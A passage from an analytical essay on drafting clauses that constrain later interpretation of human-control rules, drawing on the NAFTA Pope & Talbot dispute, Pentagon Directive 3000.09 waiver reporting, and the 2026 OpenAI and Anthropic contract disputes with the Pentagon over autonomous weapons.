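California requires thorough reviews, yet Cigna is accused of conducting empty ones, so vague wording does not solve this problem. A drafter worried about empty compliance can set a minimum for results instead of time, such as catching 80% of planted errors, which is much harder to fake. This approach suits benefit claims, which often have a right answer, better than judgments about how many civilian deaths an attack can justify.

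### Precise rules may never win agreement

This objection is strongest for treaties that need consensus. The United Arab Emirates wanted the Geneva text to avoid any single model of human control, and Australia said it could not support wording that required the listed measures in all circumstances. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The November conference then ended with only a minimal consensus, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

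Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that negotiable exceptions would make a strict default easier for military powers to accept. The Geneva drafts instead applied one list of measures to all autonomous weapons, and there was a long argument over whether the list was compulsory. The idea of negotiable exceptions therefore remains largely untested. It might fail too, because a government that expects to need many exceptions has little to gain from accepting the default.

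The objection is much weaker where one body can write the text. The benefits agency's director could adopt a two-minute minimum immediately, and the Pentagon could put version 2 into its directive without asking another government. Allies could also agree on stricter wording among themselves. Disagreement among 128 states would not explain a refusal by any of them.

Ukraine's delegate observed that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, even in a consensus negotiation, but states should be aware of the consequences when they adopt it. A drafter who can win only one precise clause should probably choose the one that specifies what a single decision may cover, because a reviewer's time and information are of little use if the decision covers a whole class of people or targets. The United Nations transcript records the chair's understanding of "specific group of targets", which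 included a similar distinction, and no state objected to it. But the distinction was part of a characterisation, and states would probably bargain much harder over the same words in a prohibition.

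## Clauses that control later interpretation

Suppose the benefits agency now requires caseworkers to read each claimant's file for at least two minutes. A manager could still announce that scrolling through a one-page summary counts as reading the file. The drafter can add clauses that settle who may interpret the rule, who must be told of an interpretation, how long it lasts and how far it may go, rather than try to define "read".

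### An interpreter outside the organisation

One such clause prevents the organisation that has to comply from making the final decision about what a requirement means: "If anyone disputes whether a review meets this requirement, the tribunal decides, and the agency must follow its reading." The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force until 2020, worked partly in this way. A foreign investor who thought a government had broken its investment rules could bring a claim before independent arbitrators.

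The clause fails if the parties can opt out, as about twenty parties to the 1968 road convention have done with the International Court of Justice. It also fails if the interpreter cannot get the records. In *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (Dervaird, Greenberg and Belman, 2002), the arbitrators asked Canada in November 2000 for the negotiating history of a disputed article. Canada's lawyer could not find any. In April 2002, after repeated requests, Canada produced about 1,500 pages, including more than 40 drafts. An outside body that interpreted a weapons standard would depend on the armed forces for nearly all its evidence, so the clause should also let it demand documents.

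Outside scrutiny also needs funding. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The NAFTA note of 2001

Governments that distrust outside interpreters can jointly reserve the final say over a treaty's meaning with a clause such as "An interpretation that all parties adopt in writing binds every tribunal that applies this treaty." NAFTA had a similar clause, which came into conflict with another clause in the Pope & Talbot case.

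NAFTA's Article 1105 required governments to treat investments in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 arbitrators hearing a claim against Canada by Pope & Talbot, an American lumber company, held that fair treatment was a duty beyond those in international law, and that Canada had broken it. On 31 July the three countries' trade ministers, meeting as the NAFTA Free Trade Commission, signed the *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). Under the notes, Article 1105 requires only the minimum standard in customary international law, which comes from the general practice of states, and fair treatment adds nothing to it. Ten days later Canada sent the notes to the arbitrators, who had not yet set the damages.

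The company objected that the ministers had amended the treaty by inserting the word "customary", because international law has other sources, such as treaties. It cited an opinion by Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, who described the note as "amending the treaty to curtail investor protection". NAFTA had a separate procedure for amendments, which required each country to approve a change through its own legal process. Canada answered that the note was an interpretation and that the arbitrators had no power to question it.

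The arbitrators decided that they did have to check. None of the drafts they had seen put "customary" before "international law" in this article, and they thought experienced negotiators would have known the difference. They would have called the note an amendment if they had needed to choose, but Canada lost even under the reading it preferred. After the company filed its claim, Canadian officials had threatened to cut its export quotas and misinformed their minister about the company's conduct. The arbitrators found the officials' behavior "egregious".

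The arbitrators' opinion that the note was an amendment therefore did not affect the outcome, and they were not neutral about a note that contradicted their own ruling. They had also seen only drafts, without the negotiators' reasons. But their complaint exposes a weakness in the power to issue binding interpretations, which lets governments change a treaty without asking their legislatures, possibly while one of them is losing a case. The arbitrators asked whether applying the note to their earlier ruling would make Canada a judge in its own cause.

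If a weapons treaty had NAFTA's clause making the parties' joint interpretations binding, the parties could declare that approving a month-long campaign counts as human judgment over every strike in it. To limit this power, a drafter could add, "A joint interpretation applies only to conduct after its publication, and a tribunal may disregard it if it changes the text." NAFTA's text included neither safeguard. The arbitrators claimed the power to disregard an interpretation that changed the text, but they read "shall be binding" as applying even to the breach they had already found.

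### Publishing interpretations and waivers

A strict publication clause would read: "No interpretation or waiver of this requirement takes effect until the department has published it with reasons." Congress adopted a weaker rule for Directive 3000.09 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration. PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* contains the text, which requires the notice to be unclassified but allows a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports to Congress until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to those reports, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act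 for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found a gap in the duty to report waivers. The department does not have to notify anyone again if it extends a waiver beyond its expected duration, so a short emergency waiver could last for years. They suggest requiring an update for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

A larger gap is that no one has to give notice of an interpretation. If army lawyers decide that a scattered tank formation is still one "specific target group", they have neither waived nor modified the directive. The weapon may also never appear in the annual report, because under their interpretation it is only semi-autonomous.

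The public knows even less than Congress. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review. The military had used defensive systems such as the Phalanx ship gun for decades, so officials were apparently placing every weapon they had outside the review, probably through the directive's exemptions. In August 2023, after the directive was revised, an official told DefenseScoop that the new process had begun but that the details were classified, and the department repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exemptions have grown, or whether reviewers have ever rejected a design because it left too little room for human judgment.

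The Pentagon has good reason to hide some of this, since a list of reviewed weapons would help an enemy work out which ones can attack without a radio link. But it could publish its interpretations without naming the weapons, much as tax authorities publish rulings with the taxpayer's name removed. For example, "a formation that has dispersed is no longer a specific target group" would reveal very little about any drone. Under the NAFTA note, the three governments agreed to publish the documents in investors' cases after removing confidential business information, but kept the right to withhold what the treaty's security exception covered. A similar exception in weapons law could easily cover nearly everything, so a drafter should require the Pentagon to publish at least the wording of each interpretation and the number of weapons it affects.

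### Interpretations that expire

An interpretation can outlast the facts that justified it. To limit this, a drafter can write: "An interpretation lapses after two years unless the department renews it and publishes new evidence for it. When it lapses, the previous interpretation applies."

No prominent human-control standard seems to have a clause that makes interpretations of it expire. The nearest examples require review of a whole text, such as the yearly review of Directive 3000.09 under the president's 2026 memorandum. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, the rules should expire after one or two years unless lawmakers renew them, so that Congress has to correct any that prove too rigid. This is riskier than letting an interpretation expire, because the human-control requirement itself would disappear if Congress missed the deadline.

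When renewal requirements fail, it is usually because renewal becomes routine. An official with forty interpretations to renew by Friday will probably sign them all, which makes the renewal a token review too. Requiring new evidence helps. For example, a clause could let the benefits agency renew a reading that allows 20-second reviews only if its caseworkers had recently caught a set share of planted errors.

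### Bans on readings that lower protection

The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to "preserve existing human command responsibility" when it updates its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. A more general clause would read: "No interpretation of this rule may remove a human decision that the rule required when it took effect."

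Both depend on a baseline. "Existing" responsibility means whatever commanders are responsible for now, and much of the evidence about that is secret. The House wording also protects responsibility but not judgment. The general clause would work only if a drafter attached a list of the protected decisions.

The ban can also protect the wrong part of a text. Britain's 2025 data act protects the safeguards for automated decisions but lets a minister redefine which decisions get them. Waivers are another way around the ban. The Senate's draft is much more detailed than the House's, but Basumallik and colleagues observe that it does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether officials could still use waivers.

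People may also disagree about what lowers protection. An air-defence system that fires without human approval reduces human control but may save the people under attack. A clause that protects "human decisions" rules out an interpretation that allows such a system. If the clause protects "people" instead, a government can defend almost any interpretation by predicting fewer deaths.

### Practice alone

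Business contracts often provide that a company that tolerates one late payment keeps its right to be paid on time. An equivalent treaty clause would read, "No practice under this treaty, however long or uniform, changes its text. The parties may change it only by amendment."

This sentence would stop a state from arguing that years of yes-or-no button pressing had changed the meaning of "control", but the state could still cite those years as evidence of what "control" always meant, which the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation allow. A second sentence could prevent that too: "Practice is not evidence of agreement on meaning unless the parties record the agreement in writing." The parties could still all agree later to ignore both sentences. A court may also accept a change that every government already accepts, as the European Court of Human Rights did with the death penalty.

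### Fixed and moving references

Many human-control standards rely on other texts. A fixed reference points to a text as it stood on a certain date, as in "Directive 3000.09 as in force on 25 January 2023". A moving reference follows the text as it changes, as in "Directive 3000.09 or any successor directive".

Neither a moving nor a fixed reference is always safer. The law on reporting waivers uses a moving reference. With a fixed one, the Pentagon could have escaped the law by issuing the directive under a new number. A fixed reference suits a drafter who likes the current text and does not trust whoever can change it. A bill in Congress that defines semi-autonomous weapons uses a fixed reference in one definition, with the words "as in effect on January 1, 2025".

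If the text doesn't specify which kind it is, the parties may argue about it. Canada argued that the customary law in the NAFTA note had not changed since a 1920s ruling that condemned only egregious conduct. Dervaird and colleagues rejected this "static conception". They reasoned that custom develops with state practice, and that states had since signed more than 1,800 investment treaties promising fair treatment. The ministers had narrowed Article 1105 by tying it to customary law, but on this view customary law had become more demanding.

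### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

The same question arose in 2026 over contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes".

OpenAI accepted that phrase and published part of its contract on 28 February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three provisions that bear on weapons:

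- The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.
- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- Under Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with its date of 25 January 2023, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through rigorous testing before deployment.

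OpenAI said that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department would have to keep to current standards even if it changed them. When someone asked online whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

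Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not fix the law as it stood at signing. American courts normally read "lawful" to mean lawful at the time someone acts. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court read savings banks' contractual duty to comply with "all applicable statutes" as including later statutes. Investment contracts that do fix the law at signing use an explicit "freezing clause", which would be unnecessary if ordinary wording had that effect. Howard and Versweyveld found no such clause in OpenAI's excerpt, and they read its sentence about Directive 3000.09 as a description of the directive, not a promise to follow it.

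Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would bind the US government, which cannot give up its power to legislate by contract. This part of their argument seems weaker, because a department that promises to use a product only in certain ways has not limited Congress, which can still override the contract. Even if the law does change, the government may owe damages, as they acknowledge.

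They are mostly right about the wording. The date gives OpenAI an argument about testing, since the parties must have had some reason to include it. The sentence about human control has no date, and the department can rewrite "Department policy" at any time. They quote Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who made the same point.

A fixed reference to department policy might not have helped OpenAI much either. Directive 3000.09 requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms. A government lawyer could therefore argue that department policy never "requires human control" and that the contract's restriction never applies. The interpretation of a fixed text can also change. Experts interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) raised a similar worry about writing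 the directive into statute, and one feared that doing so might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

OpenAI had more success on surveillance. On 2 March it announced an addition to the contract in which the department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Because the contract now includes the department's own interpretation of a limit it must follow, the department would find it hard to adopt a narrower reading later. The announcement included no equivalent for autonomous weapons.

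For weapons, OpenAI relies on practical limits as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, it operates its own safety software, and its staff with security clearances monitor the work. These limits don't depend on how the Pentagon reads its policy. They are better suited to restricting a drone that has to find targets without a connection than planning software that draws up target lists on a server.

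### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic would accept "all lawful purposes" only with exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but said that today's AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Unlike OpenAI's sentence, an exception for fully autonomous weapons does not refer to any law or policy, so the Pentagon could not weaken it by editing a directive.

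The government objected to a supplier setting such a limit at all. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

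The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also restricted other contractors' use of its models. It made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

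The lawsuits concern the designations and will not settle what human control requires or who should interpret a limit in such a contract. "Fully autonomous" is also open to interpretation, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily disagree about whether it covers a swarm that hunts a scattered formation. If Anthropic decides, an unelected supplier interprets a limit on military operations, perhaps during one, but the Pentagon would be interpreting a limit on itself. A contract could instead name an arbitrator with a security clearance and let the operation continue until the arbitrator rules. That would answer part of the government's objection, but not the part about who should set the limit.

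### What the clauses cost

Each of these clauses makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a tribunal decides that a caseworker must telephone every claimant before a refusal, and later tests show that the calls catch almost no errors. If a clause bans lowering protection, nobody could relax that requirement without amending the rule. A tribunal that foresees this may avoid strict interpretations from the start, so the ban could leave claimants with less protection. Fixed references have the same problem, because a contract tied to the 2023 directive would keep that edition's exemptions even if a later edition removed them.

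The clauses also give lawyers more to argue about. In the Pope & Talbot case, both sides had to argue over whether the note was valid, whether it applied retroactively and what it meant. The governments of Mexico and the United States also made submissions. The tribunal awarded damages more than a year after it found a breach, and the note did not change who won.

A party that can neither reinterpret a text nor amend it may abandon it. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines allows no reservations, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states chose to leave it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Anthropic kept its two exceptions and lost the contract, so those exceptions don't limit what the Pentagon does with other companies' models. The Pentagon could withdraw its own directive even more easily.

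This kind of pressure is a reason to combine strict limits on interpretation with a workable way to amend the text, such as the 1968 road convention's rule that silence counts as consent. A ban on lowering protection achieves little when an organisation can rewrite its text at will, as the Pentagon can, because the next edition can drop the ban. A duty to publish interpretations is more useful in that case, especially if Congress imposes it by statute, and it still lets the Pentagon correct its mistakes.
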